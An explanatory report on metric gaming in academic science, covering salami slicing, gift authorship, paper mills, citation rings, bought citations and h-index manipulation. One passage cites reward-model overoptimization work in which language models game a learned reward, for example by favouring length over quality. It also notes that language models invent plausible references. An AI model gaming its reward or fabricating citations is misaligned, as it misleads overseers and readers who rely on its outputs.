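# Metric Gaming in Academic Science: What It Shows About Research Steered by Measurable Outputs

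## What research metrics stand for and what counts as gaming them

Universities and funding agencies judge scientists largely by numbers: how many papers they publish, how often other papers cite them, and how prominent the journals are. Each number is a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that people cannot measure directly, which here is good research. Metric gaming is any action that raises the number and that the researcher would not have taken if the number did not exist. For example, a researcher who splits one study into three papers only because three count for more than one is gaming the publication count.

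*Fraud by Numbers* (Biagioli, 2020) describes the usual assumption that research misconduct grows out of "publish or perish" conditions, in which scientists who publish too little lose their jobs. That is plausible, but a metric can also mislead when nobody intends it to. Anyone who rewards research by its outputs needs to tell the two cases apart, because easing career pressure would reduce only the deliberate kind.

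### Why anyone uses a proxy

The worth of a finding takes years to become clear, and universities have to fill posts before then. Citations are only a rough sign of worth, but they give an idea of the delay. In *The Journal Impact Factor*, Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) followed papers from 1985 for thirty years and found that physics papers received 16% of their citations in the first two years, and psychology papers 7%. Biomedical papers, the quickest of the four fields they plotted, took eight years to collect half their citations, and social science papers took fourteen. Prizes are slower still. In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, Hirsch examined twenty years of Nobel laureates in physics and noted that the prize often comes long after a researcher's most productive period.

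Research is also hard to judge from outside. A hiring committee may have no members who work on the candidate's problem, and reading every applicant's papers carefully would take weeks. Hirsch defends counting on the grounds that a publication record holds a great deal of information, which different readers will weigh by different criteria, and that scarce posts and grants force some comparison, "even if potentially distasteful". Critics of metrics tend to pass over this need for comparison too quickly. Without numbers, a committee often falls back on letters and reputation. Biagioli reports that advocates of metrics contrast open counts with opaque peer judgement.

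### The main proxies

The publication count is the oldest research metric. In 1830 the computing pioneer Charles Babbage suggested that counting publications might identify eminent scientists, but he persuaded almost nobody, according to an article by Alex Csiszar excerpted in *New Article* (Price, 2017). The idea caught on later in the century. In 1867 the Royal Society of London began to publish a catalogue of all the papers in scientific periodicals since 1800, sorted by author and numbered. The Society meant it as a search tool, but reviewers immediately started comparing authors' totals. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had 478 papers, partly because he had sent his results to the Paris academy's weekly journal in instalments of two to five pages.

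A citation count is the number of later papers that refer to a given paper or to an author's work. Counting citations on a large scale became practical in the 1960s, when the Institute for Scientific Information, a Philadelphia company, published its *Science Citation Index*. Its indexers typed millions of references into computers. *How to See a Paradigm* traces the present preoccupation with citation metrics largely to this company.

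The same company produced the journal impact factor. The company's founder, Eugene Garfield, proposed the idea with a colleague in 1963, and the figures first appeared for journals in general in 1975. A journal's impact factor for 2016 is the number of citations that its 2014 and 2015 contents received in 2016, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. For the biology journal *Cell*, Larivière and Sugimoto counted 26,570 citations and 869 articles and reviews, which gives about 30.6. Garfield intended the figure for librarians choosing which journals to buy. Evaluators later applied it to individual papers. According to Biagioli, this appealed to them because a new article gets its journal's number on the day it appears, while its own citations take some five to eight years to build up.

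A journal's quartile is a coarser version of the same thing. Quartiles divide the journals in a subject into four groups, ranked by a citation indicator. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) defines Q1 as the top 25%. Chinese institutions began paying cash for indexed papers in the 1990s and later moved towards paying by quartile.

Hirsch, a physicist, proposed the h-index in 2005. It is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h-index of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, and he warned that a single number can only roughly approximate a person's work. He also foresaw that authors who wanted a higher h-index would direct self-citations to papers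 just short of the citations needed to raise it. By 2021, universities, research managers and policy-makers were using the index widely (Fraumann and Mutz, 2021, *The h-index*).

The significance threshold is used to judge a result, while the other metrics are used to judge a person or a journal. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this threshold as a convenient limit in the 1920s. A p-value below 0.05 has since become a proxy for a result being worth publishing, which gives researchers a reason to try several analyses and report the one that falls below the threshold, a practice known as p-hacking.

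### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Writers commonly credit that version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the spread of audit through British higher education.

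Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a version of which the American psychologist Donald Campbell had presented at a conference in 1974. According to the law, the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law covers more than Goodhart's, under which a publication count stops being informative about research. It also covers the research itself getting worse because people are busy producing countable papers.

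### How a proxy and its goal come apart

Neither law explains the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a decision-maker who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who accepts everything that scores above some cutoff. In research, the decision-maker is a hiring committee or a funder.

In the regressional case, which is the simplest, M equals G plus random noise, so a committee that selects for high M selects partly for luck. Suppose merit and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Candidates who score ten points above average are then, on average, only five points above average in merit. The same problem arises when a committee grades a single paper by its journal's prestige. Larivière and Sugimoto found that only about 30% of papers in a typical journal reach the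 journal's own impact factor, because a few heavily cited papers pull up the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly mild on the bell-curve model, where the highest scorer still has the highest expected merit, but not if extreme luck is more common than extreme merit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the correlation between M and G can then turn negative among the top scores, so that a higher score there predicts lower merit. Whether this happens with research metrics is an open question. Citation counts are very unequal, but we can't tell from the inequality alone how much of it is due to merit.

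Extremal failures occur when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among authors who write with two or three colleagues, a longer list of papers probably means more work. But some physics collaborations put more than a thousand names on a paper, and a very long list of papers there mainly indicates membership. Hirsch noticed the problem and suggested adjusting h for the number of co-authors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolating within known data and extremal failure to extrapolating beyond them, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly.

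In the causal case, the evaluator changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Larivière and Sugimoto cite a comparison of identical papers published in two different journals, in which the copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received, on average, twice as many citations as the other. A department that sees its best work in famous journals, and therefore presses everyone to submit to them, can raise its citation count without improving its research.

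Adversarial failures require a second party with its own aims. Larivière and Sugimoto recount the case of a journal editor who handled 82 manuscripts for other journals in his field and suggested 622 extra references, almost all to the journal he edited. That journal's impact factor rose from 3.089 to 8.145 in a year. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between agents who had conflicting aims from the start and agents whose aims the reward has changed. They describe the second group with an equation in which the agent's new goal equals the old goal plus the evaluator's metric, and career pressure is that added term. If a university could remove that pressure, this kind of adversarial failure would disappear, but regressional and extremal failures would remain because they require only selection.

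*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The historical point is fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the early discussions. It matters less to a funder, who loses money on work that scored well by luck whatever the effect is called.

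### Gaming, fraud and honest error

This report counts it as gaming when a researcher acts to move a metric and would not have done so if the metric did not exist. The definition comes from *A Security Perspective on Publication Metrics*, in which the computer scientists Jonker and Mauw treat a metric as a system that someone might attack. They also point out that much of what is wrong with metrics requires no attacker and so does not involve gaming. For example, Google Scholar almost always gives a researcher a higher h-index than the Web of Science database does, because it uses a looser definition of a publication, and retracted papers still count toward the h-index.

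By that test Cauchy was not gaming, because he published his instalments decades before the Royal Society's catalogue let anyone look up his total. A mathematician who publishes in instalments today to impress a promotion committee is gaming, though the two publication lists might look alike. The definition's weakness is that it depends on what a researcher would have published without the reward, which nobody can determine from a single case. Jonker and Mauw therefore map every part of the publication record that a person could alter to change a score, without trying to establish intent. The alternative is to compare many researchers with and without the reward.

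Fraud differs from metric gaming because it concerns whether the research record is false. The United States government defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Biagioli argues that much manipulation of metrics falls outside this definition because it does not change the content of the paper. For example, scholars can agree to cite one another on unrelated topics without inventing any data. He also describes a scientist who made up three co-authors with posts at Caltech, but who had not necessarily invented data either. Fraud and gaming overlap when someone fabricates a dataset to earn a publication bonus, whereas fabricating one to rescue a favourite theory is only fraud. Honest error is neither, because the researcher did not mean to mislead and would have made the mistake with or without the metric.

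A young scientist who runs small, noisy studies because everyone in the laboratory always has is a common case that fits the definition of gaming badly. The habit would continue if the metric were abolished, so it is not gaming. But it may have spread because laboratories that worked this way published more and trained more students.

### Three questions to ask of any failure

That case shows why it helps to ask the same questions about every failure, including whether it changes when the reward changes. If a country stops paying for papers in top journals and its scientists' behaviour shifts, the reward was at least part of the cause. The shift doesn't show how the reward worked, since the same people may have changed their behaviour or different people may have been hired.

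Students on a course exercise and professors with permanent posts have less to gain from a significant result than postdoctoral researchers whose contracts are ending. If the students and professors make the same errors as often, career pressure is not necessary for those errors, although they may have picked up habits from colleagues who were under pressure.

Does it appear where nobody has a career or an intention at all? This is possible to test, with simulations and with software. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories to language models that learn from a reward model, a program trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The paper gives a hypothetical example of causal failure: if informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are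 no better. No one in this story wants tenure. (The paper set the adversarial case aside, judging the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate their own scoring.)

A yes to this last question matters most, because the failure then needs only a proxy that does not match the goal exactly, some variety among the people or procedures producing the outputs, and a rule that keeps or copies the highest scorers. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as this kind of selection, with each generation drawn from the survivors of the one before. Any scheme that rewards research for its outputs can meet these conditions. Even if ambitious scientists were replaced with indifferent ones, or with programs, the rule would still favour whatever raises the score, including methods that do not serve the goal.

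That means the failure can recur, though its severity depends on how noisy the proxy is and how strong the selection is. A yes also doesn't rule out career pressure as a cause, since a failure can have more than one sufficient cause. False findings might come both from scientists who need jobs and from a literature that keeps whatever results have p-values below 0.05. Scientists at a university that made every post permanent would still be publishing in that literature.

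## Inflating publication counts: split papers, added authors and bought papers

A publication count treats a short study the same as a long one, and it usually credits every co-author with the whole paper. A researcher can therefore raise the count by splitting work into more papers, adding names to each paper, or buying a paper or a place on one. Some of these practices harm readers much more than others. An undeserved co-authorship misleads a hiring committee but doesn't change the findings, while a fabricated cancer study can mislead anyone who builds on it.

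### Splitting and repeating a study

Salami slicing means splitting one study into several papers to raise the publication count. The researcher has to do some extra writing and go through several rounds of review, and each paper reports less than one combined paper would. The risk of punishment is small because splitting is often legitimate. For example, a project that follows thousands of people for decades answers many separate questions, which are better reported in separate articles. The usual sign of slicing is a group of papers with the same authors, recruitment dates and methods that report closely related outcomes without mentioning one another, but even then an outsider can only guess at the motive.

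Readers have to find all the pieces before they can judge the study. The damage is easiest to calculate in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies and gives larger samples more weight. Suppose five trials of a blood-pressure drug have 100 patients each. Four find no effect and one finds a fall of 10 points, so the pooled estimate is 2 points. If the fifth team reports the same patients in three papers and the analyst counts these as separate trials, the total becomes seven trials and the estimate rises to 30/7, or about 4.3 points. The result also looks more certain than it is, because the analyst calculates the margin of error for 700 patients instead of 500, which makes it about 15% too narrow.

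Duplicate publication means publishing the same study twice without saying so, perhaps in two journals or two languages. A labelled translation does no harm. Duplicating a paper takes less work than slicing but is riskier, since text-matching software can find the second copy and the journal may retract it. In a meta-analysis, a duplicate has the same effect as in the example above. Some duplicates are published without being caught. For example, the identical papers that Larivière and Sugimoto cited when comparing journals had both appeared in print.

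### Adding authors

Adding someone who did no real work takes almost no credit away from the other authors, because a simple count gives every author full credit for the paper. If four colleagues each write one paper a year and all four sign every paper, each has four papers instead of one, though the group has still produced only four. Dividing the credit for each paper by the number of authors would remove the gain.

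Extra names don't make the findings worse, but they obscure who is responsible for them, and a committee can't tell who ran the experiments and who only lent a name. This is hard to detect from the paper itself, so most of the evidence comes from asking researchers. Fire and Guestrin cite surveys by Fong and Wilhite, who wrote to more than 110,000 scholars in 18 disciplines and received about 12,000 responses. Fong and Wilhite concluded that misattributed authorship was widespread. Most researchers disapproved of such manipulation, but many felt pressured to take part. Only about one in nine scholars responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the surveys can't give a reliable rate. They are still good evidence that some authors add names because of the reward.

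### What shorter papers and longer author lists prove

Fire and Guestrin looked for the effects of Goodhart's law in data on more than 120 million papers, although they drew many of their results from a subset of about 22 million with at least five references each. In that subset, the mean number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. In a second dataset, the mean length of a paper fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who began publishing in 2000 averaged 4.05 papers in their first ten years, compared with 1.55 for those who began in 1950. Fire and Guestrin conclude that the number of publications is no longer a good metric.

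That conclusion is right if it means that a count from 2014 can't be compared with one from 1950. But larger teams would produce much of this pattern even without gaming. Fire and Guestrin cite an analysis by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 researchers over more than a century. After adjustment for co-authorship, the publication rate had not risen in any discipline overall and had mostly fallen. Both real teamwork and gift authorship fit that result, since both spread the credit for a paper over more people. Splitting studies into ever smaller papers fits it badly, because that should have raised output per researcher even after the adjustment, unless each study also took more work than before.

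A change in the kind of work scientists do could explain the longer author lists without any gaming. In Fire and Guestrin's figures for 2009, papers on microRNA, a kind of small RNA molecule, averaged 6.24 authors, while papers on a topic in signal processing averaged 3.00. Laboratory biology often needs several specialists. If it makes up a growing share of science, the overall average rises even when author lists within each field stay the same length.

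The average paper became 4.3 pages shorter between 1950 and 1990 but only 1.7 pages shorter over the next 24 years, so the decline slowed during the period when the h-index and cash payments for papers appeared. Journals have also moved methods and data into online supplements, which page counts leave out. Some short papers are surely pieces of split studies, but the averages don't show how many.

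### Buying a place on a paper

The motive is much clearer when someone pays. A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or low-quality papers, or places on their author lists. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses, which appear to serve customers mainly in India, the Middle East, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The median asking price was $788 for the first author's position on an article, $676 for the second and $420 for the fifth. The most expensive position was listed at $5,631. These are advertised prices, not records of sales, and one business registered in Russia supplied more than two-thirds of the advertisements.

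The advertisements also show that customers are buying a journal's rank and indexing. Four of the seven businesses never name the journal but often state these, for example "Scopus Q1". About 64% of the advertisements mention Scopus, a database of journals and their citations. Some institutions give credit only for papers in journals that such a database covers. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) describes a Russian company, International Publisher, that listed the journal's quartile, the number of slots, the price and the deadline. It disclosed the journal's title only after payment, so its customers can't have cared much about who would read the paper. The company claimed on its website to have sold 5,961 slots by March 2022.

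The buyer pays a fee and risks a retraction, but retraction is unlikely. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of suspected mill papers from several collections and matched roughly 30,000 of them to a publication database. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of those. Some of the rest may be legitimate, and some will still be retracted, but Richardson and colleagues expect that only about 25% of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted.

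Papers with bought authorship tend to have unusual author lists, which may combine people from several countries who have never worked together. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) identifies researchers whose collaborations fit this profile, then checks them against a database of retractions and a list of papers containing "tortured phrases" (awkward rewordings of scientific terms). A real new collaboration can also have an unusual author list, so the pattern is only a reason to look more closely.

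Nearly 2,000 papers list an author at the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a fake research network. According to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026), it is an authorship-for-sale scheme, and patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite its papers. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) adds that authors in the network cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder. A citation in a guideline does not prove that any treatment depends on the paper, but a doctor reading the guideline has no reason to suspect a problem.

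### How fabricated papers reach indexed journals

A mill can produce papers cheaply by reusing a template and changing the gene or the disease. It can also reuse images, which makes it possible to link the papers. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared images, using reports on PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published work. Within each group of linked papers, most had appeared at around the same time and with the same few publishers, as one would expect if a mill drew on a stock of images and placed its papers in batches. Journals had retracted only about a third of the 2,213 papers, although two different experiments can't have produced the same image.

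Some mills seem to have help inside the journals. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper. Richardson and colleagues tested whether any editors had accepted papers that later drew retractions or PubPeer comments more often than chance would explain. They identified 45, or 0.25% of the journal's editors. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of the articles it later retracted, and 25 of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. The figures may overstate the concentration somewhat, because a journal that investigates one group will find more problems in that group. Richardson and colleagues cannot tell whether the editors were paid, and some may have been trading favours instead.

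The clearest evidence that the metric drives this trade comes from a business called the Academic Research and Development Association, or ARDA, which guarantees publication in the journals on its list. Scopus sometimes drops a journal over poor editorial standards, and it later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020. The rate for all Scopus journals was 0.5%. ARDA took one group of dropped journals off its website in May 2021 and replaced them with others. A dropped journal can still print papers and people can still read them, but the papers no longer earn credit at institutions that require indexing. When the reward moved, so did the business. (Its customers seem unconcerned about subject matter: a journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts.)

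It is less clear who feels the need to buy papers. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write theirs, or writing papers for others. The figure combines these practices, so it doesn't show how common each is. But it suggests that such behaviour is ordinary in some hospitals, where a young doctor might be influenced by colleagues as well as by the promotion rules.

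For readers, the harm is concentrated in topics where data are easy to fake. Richardson and colleagues compared several areas of RNA biology and found that journals corrected a similar share of papers in each, about 1.5% to 2.5%. Retractions ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. If closer scrutiny alone explained the differences in retractions, correction rates should have varied as well.

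### How much of the cancer literature comes from paper mills

Most mill papers probably escape detection, so lists of detected papers can't show how common they are. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this for cancer research in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They trained BERT, a language model, to use titles and abstracts to distinguish 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected mill products from an equal number of presumed genuine ones. They then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The share of each year's papers that it flagged rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

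A flag means only that the wording resembles that of retracted mill papers. To estimate the true share we need two error rates. Sensitivity is the fraction of mill papers that the model flags, and specificity is the fraction of genuine papers that it leaves alone. The flagged papers consist of the mill papers it caught plus the genuine ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

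Rearranging gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Scancar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.87 in two separate tests. Specificity was 0.96 on papers set aside from the original sample and 0.99 on a second set, whose mill papers came from volunteers who look for manipulated images. With a specificity of 0.96, the true share is (0.0987 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.96 − 1), or 7.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other values, holding sensitivity at 0.87.

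| Specificity | Estimated true share of mill papers | Flagged papers that are really from mills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.3% | 91% |
| 0.96 | 7.1% | 62% |
| 0.93 | 3.6% | 32% |
| 0.90 | about zero | about zero |

If specificity is 0.96 rather than 0.99, the estimate falls by almost a third, and another three-point drop halves what is left. The published confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% includes none of this uncertainty, because it reflects only the sampling of papers. Scancar and colleagues warn that about 30% of flagged papers could be false positives, but they assume that 10% of papers come from mills. With a specificity of 0.96, that would have produced a flagged share of 12.3%. At the same specificity, the share they observed implies that about 38% of flagged papers are false positives.

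Their results also give some idea of which specificity estimate to believe. The model flagged only 2% of papers from the United States, so it can't be wrongly flagging 4% of genuine American papers. The same reasoning puts specificity near 0.99 for papers from the early 2000s. Specificity is harder to judge for China, which accounts for about two-thirds of all flags and had 36% of its cancer papers flagged. The genuine papers used to test the model came largely from Nordic countries and four leading journals. A genuine but routine microRNA study from a Chinese hospital might look much more like a paper mill's template than those papers do.

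Scancar and colleagues think this bias is unlikely, partly because 90% of the mill papers that the model missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But the 90% should be compared with the share among mill papers, which made up half the test set, since only those can be missed. Few of the genuine papers had Chinese first authors, so the overall figure of 47% implies that about nine in ten of the mill papers did. The model therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others, so the comparison is weak evidence about how it classifies genuine Chinese papers.

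Still, only a very large bias could explain the result away. Even if the model wrongly flagged one in five honest Chinese papers, the formula would attribute nearly a quarter of Chinese cancer papers to mills, and those alone would make up more than 4% of all the cancer papers screened. As independent support, the model flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had already found wrong gene sequences or cell lines, though honest laboratories make such errors too. A true share between 4% and 10% seems reasonable, compared with an earlier estimate of 3% for biomedicine as a whole.

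The screening also helps show how fast the problem is growing. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles every 15. They acknowledge that more searching alone would make the count of suspected papers rise. The cancer model applied the same standard to every year, and the share of papers it flagged rose about fifteenfold in roughly two decades, doubling about every five years. The comparison is rough, since cancer research isn't all of science and the real growth was faster if the early flags were mostly mistakes. But it suggests that better detection accounts for part of the 1.5-year figure. The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons: publishers may be fighting back, PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers,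 or mills may have switched to new templates since generative AI arrived, in which case the model would be missing more of their papers each year.

### Fabricated references

A fabricated reference cites a paper that does not exist. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one affected paper in 277 for 2026, or 36 per 10,000. The 56.9 figure therefore seems to count references, since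 one paper can contain several fabricated ones.

The fourteenfold rise in fabricated references is more likely to come from careless use of language models than from gaming. A fabricated reference doesn't add to the author's publication count. It doesn't raise anyone's citation count either, because the cited paper doesn't exist, so someone trading citations would cite real papers. Language models invent plausible references, and earlier studies found that 30% to 69% of model-generated references in biomedical contexts were fabricated. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with these tools would have passed review and been published. Most of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references.

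The audit measures how often nobody checked the references. As Practical Neurology points out, it could not determine the cause of any fabricated reference. Some probably do come from paper mills. For example, two authors shared 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references. A researcher who uses a language model to write extra papers for a promotion is also gaming the publication count and may leave in a fabricated reference, but so may a hurried author with a permanent post and no interest in the count.

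The system probably misses many cases. About 91% of the references it marked as fabricated were fabricated, but Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many it overlooked. According to Retraction Watch, *Nature* separately estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references. The motive behind a fabricated reference makes no difference to a reader. In one 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the auditors checked did not exist, though they carried the names of real urologists.

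## Inflating citation counts and the h-index

Researchers cite a paper to credit an idea, justify a method or dispute a result. Evaluators who count citations assume that the total shows how useful other researchers found the work. That is only roughly true even when everyone is honest, since a citation that criticises a paper counts as much as one that praises it. But citation counts have a clear advantage over publication counts, because most citations have to come from other people. Researchers, journals and universities have found several ways around this requirement.

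### Citations from oneself, from friends and under pressure

The easiest way to inflate a citation count is to cite oneself. Some self-citation is normal because, as Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, every scientist builds on their own earlier research. It becomes gaming when the reference is included only to raise the count. Retraction Watch's *Editor-in-chief resigns amid probes of alleged citation manipulation, data errors* describes a reviewer who found trivial sentences scattered through an article by a scientist with a self-citation problem, such as "Novel drugs and vaccines are being made or designed by scientists". An author can attach almost any pharmacology paper to a sentence like that. The habit can spread through a country when promotion depends on citations, as seems to have happened in Italy.

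Committees can leave self-citations out of the total, so trading citations with other people is safer than citing oneself. Members of a citation ring systematically cite one another. If ten researchers each publish two papers a year, and every paper cites three papers by each of the other nine, each member gains 54 citations a year, none of them a self-citation. Paper mills can do the same with the papers they sell. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 retracted papers, more than 90% of which came from three Chinese mills that cited one another in over 40% of cases.

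Editors and reviewers can also demand citations. An author whose paper is under review has a strong reason to comply, because adding a few references takes minutes and refusing might get the paper rejected. Wilhite and Fong, who also ran the surveys on authorship, described this "coercive citation" in *Science* in 2012. Coercion is hard to prove from a single request, because journals choose reviewers for their expertise and a reviewer's own papers will often be relevant. A large number of requests is stronger evidence. The editor who suggested 622 extra references asked for between seven and eight per manuscript.

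Universities can also inflate their citation counts by paying scientists elsewhere to list them as an affiliation, because the major rankings count the citations of everyone who does. If a university with 200 researchers who average 50 citations each adds a scientist with 3,000 citations this way, its average rises to about 65 without any new research. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a highly cited chemist whose employer suspended him for claiming affiliations with Russian and Saudi universities. This single case doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

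### Why a few well-placed citations raise the h-index

Suppose a researcher has seven papers with 10, 8, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4 citations. Six of them have at least five citations, but only three have at least six, so the h-index is 5. If a friend then cites each of the three papers that have 5, the counts become 10, 8, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4. Six papers now have at least six citations, so the h-index rises to 6, while the researcher's total rises only from 43 to 46.

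The h-index would have stayed at 5 if the same three citations, or even a thousand more, had gone to the most cited paper. The h-index depends only on how many papers pass a threshold, so more citations to a paper already well above it have no effect. Honest readers cite whichever paper they need, so a large share of their citations don't raise the index. Someone gaming the index can look up which papers are just below the threshold and direct every citation to them.

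The next step, to 7, takes more citations. The researcher needs seven, one for each of the four papers with 6 and three for the paper with 4. After that, no number of citations will raise the h-index to 8, because the researcher has only seven papers, so anyone who buys citations has a reason to buy papers as well. In general, an h-index of h requires at least h papers with at least h citations each, or at least h² citations in all, so doubling the h-index quadruples the minimum number of citations.

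Other indices have different weak points. The g-index, which Jonker and Mauw define alongside the h-index, is the largest number g such that an author's g most cited papers have at least g² citations between them. The researcher above started with a g-index of 6, since the top six papers had 39 citations, more than the 36 required, but all seven had only 43, short of the 49 needed for a g-index of 7. Reaching 7 would have taken six more citations to any of these papers, so the researcher could have bought all six for a single paper.

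### Buying citations for a researcher who does not exist

Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to know whether a scientist can buy citations. To see whether doing so would be worthwhile, they emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's top-ranked universities and asked how they evaluated candidates. Most of the 574 who replied considered citations, and over 60% of those took the figures mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% responded, so these percentages are shaky, and people with strong views about metrics may have been more likely to answer. Still, these universities have more resources than most for reading candidates' papers, so academics elsewhere may rely on citations at least as much.

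The team then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles by following links between co-authors, starting from their own. They found 1,016 authors who had at least 200 citations and ten papers, and whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a single year, with that jump making up at least a quarter of their total. Of these, 114 had received 18 or more citations from a single paper. The team picked five of the most extreme cases and compared each with an author who had a similar field, career length, output and citation total.

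On average, 96% of the citations that the five received in their best year were missing from Scopus, which covers only journals that a board has reviewed. For the matched authors, the share was 43%. For each of the five, the team also examined the ten papers that cited them most. In 18 of these 50 papers, the references to the suspicious author appeared only in the bibliography. One two-page paper had a single reference in its text but listed the suspicious author 29 times in its bibliography.

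One scientist received exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers in the same year, 2,025 in all. This is probably the same person as one of the five, whose ten heaviest citing papers all listed the same 45 articles. If all 45 citing papers did so, each of those articles gained 45 citations, exactly the number needed for an h-index of 45. It is hard to explain this pattern unless somebody knew how the index works.

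The team invented a researcher and his university to see how much checking Google Scholar does. They had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news that cited only one another, and uploaded them under his name to three websites that host papers without peer review. His Google Scholar profile showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and he ranked 36th among scientists who listed fake news as an interest. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce exactly those figures, although some of the references were to papers the team had never written. One of the websites deleted the articles after two weeks, but the citations stayed on his profile.

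The team had noticed that many of the papers citing one of the five suspicious authors came from an account linked to a website selling an "H-index & Citations Booster". Posing as the invented researcher, they paid $300 for 50 citations and named ten of his articles to receive them. The citations arrived within 40 days, in five papers. Four of these papers discussed politics and fake news but appeared consecutively in one special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Two of the five didn't mention any of the works in their bibliographies in the text. The team also searched the journal and found 11 authors whose work several papers had cited in identical blocks of ten or more references.

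The seller charged $500 for 100 citations, so at that rate the 2,025 citations above would cost about $10,000. A researcher who needs only three would still have to buy a pack of 50. When someone buys citations, there is none of the usual doubt about motive, because there would be no reason to buy them if they weren't counted.

The study proves that a market exists but doesn't show how large it is. The 1,016 authors with large jumps amount to about one profile in 1,600. Some may have had a real success, but the search would also miss anyone who bought a few citations every year. A version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 has a more cautious title, *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

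*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes an experiment in which a research group in Granada spent less than half a day assembling six fake documents that cited all of the group's own work. The citation counts of its youngest members rose sixfold. Jonker and Mauw left the study out of their references on the grounds that the group had used it to increase its own h-index. By 2025, Google Scholar's profiles had included one for a highly cited cat. The platform still appeared to have done nothing about citation manipulation that year, according to Richardson in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (2025).

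### How journals raise their impact factors

The impact factor is an average of citations to the papers a journal published in the previous two years. An extra citation to any of those papers raises it equally, but citations to older papers don't count, so an editor who wants to raise the figure has to ask authors to cite the journal's recent papers.

Small journals' impact factors are much easier to inflate. A journal that published 100 articles in two years needs only 100 extra citations to raise its impact factor by one point, while *Cell* would have needed 869. The formula also counts citations to everything in the journal but divides only by the number of articles and reviews. Any citation to an editorial or letter therefore raises the impact factor, while publishing the piece does not lower it, so a journal can benefit from publishing them whether or not it intends to game the metric.

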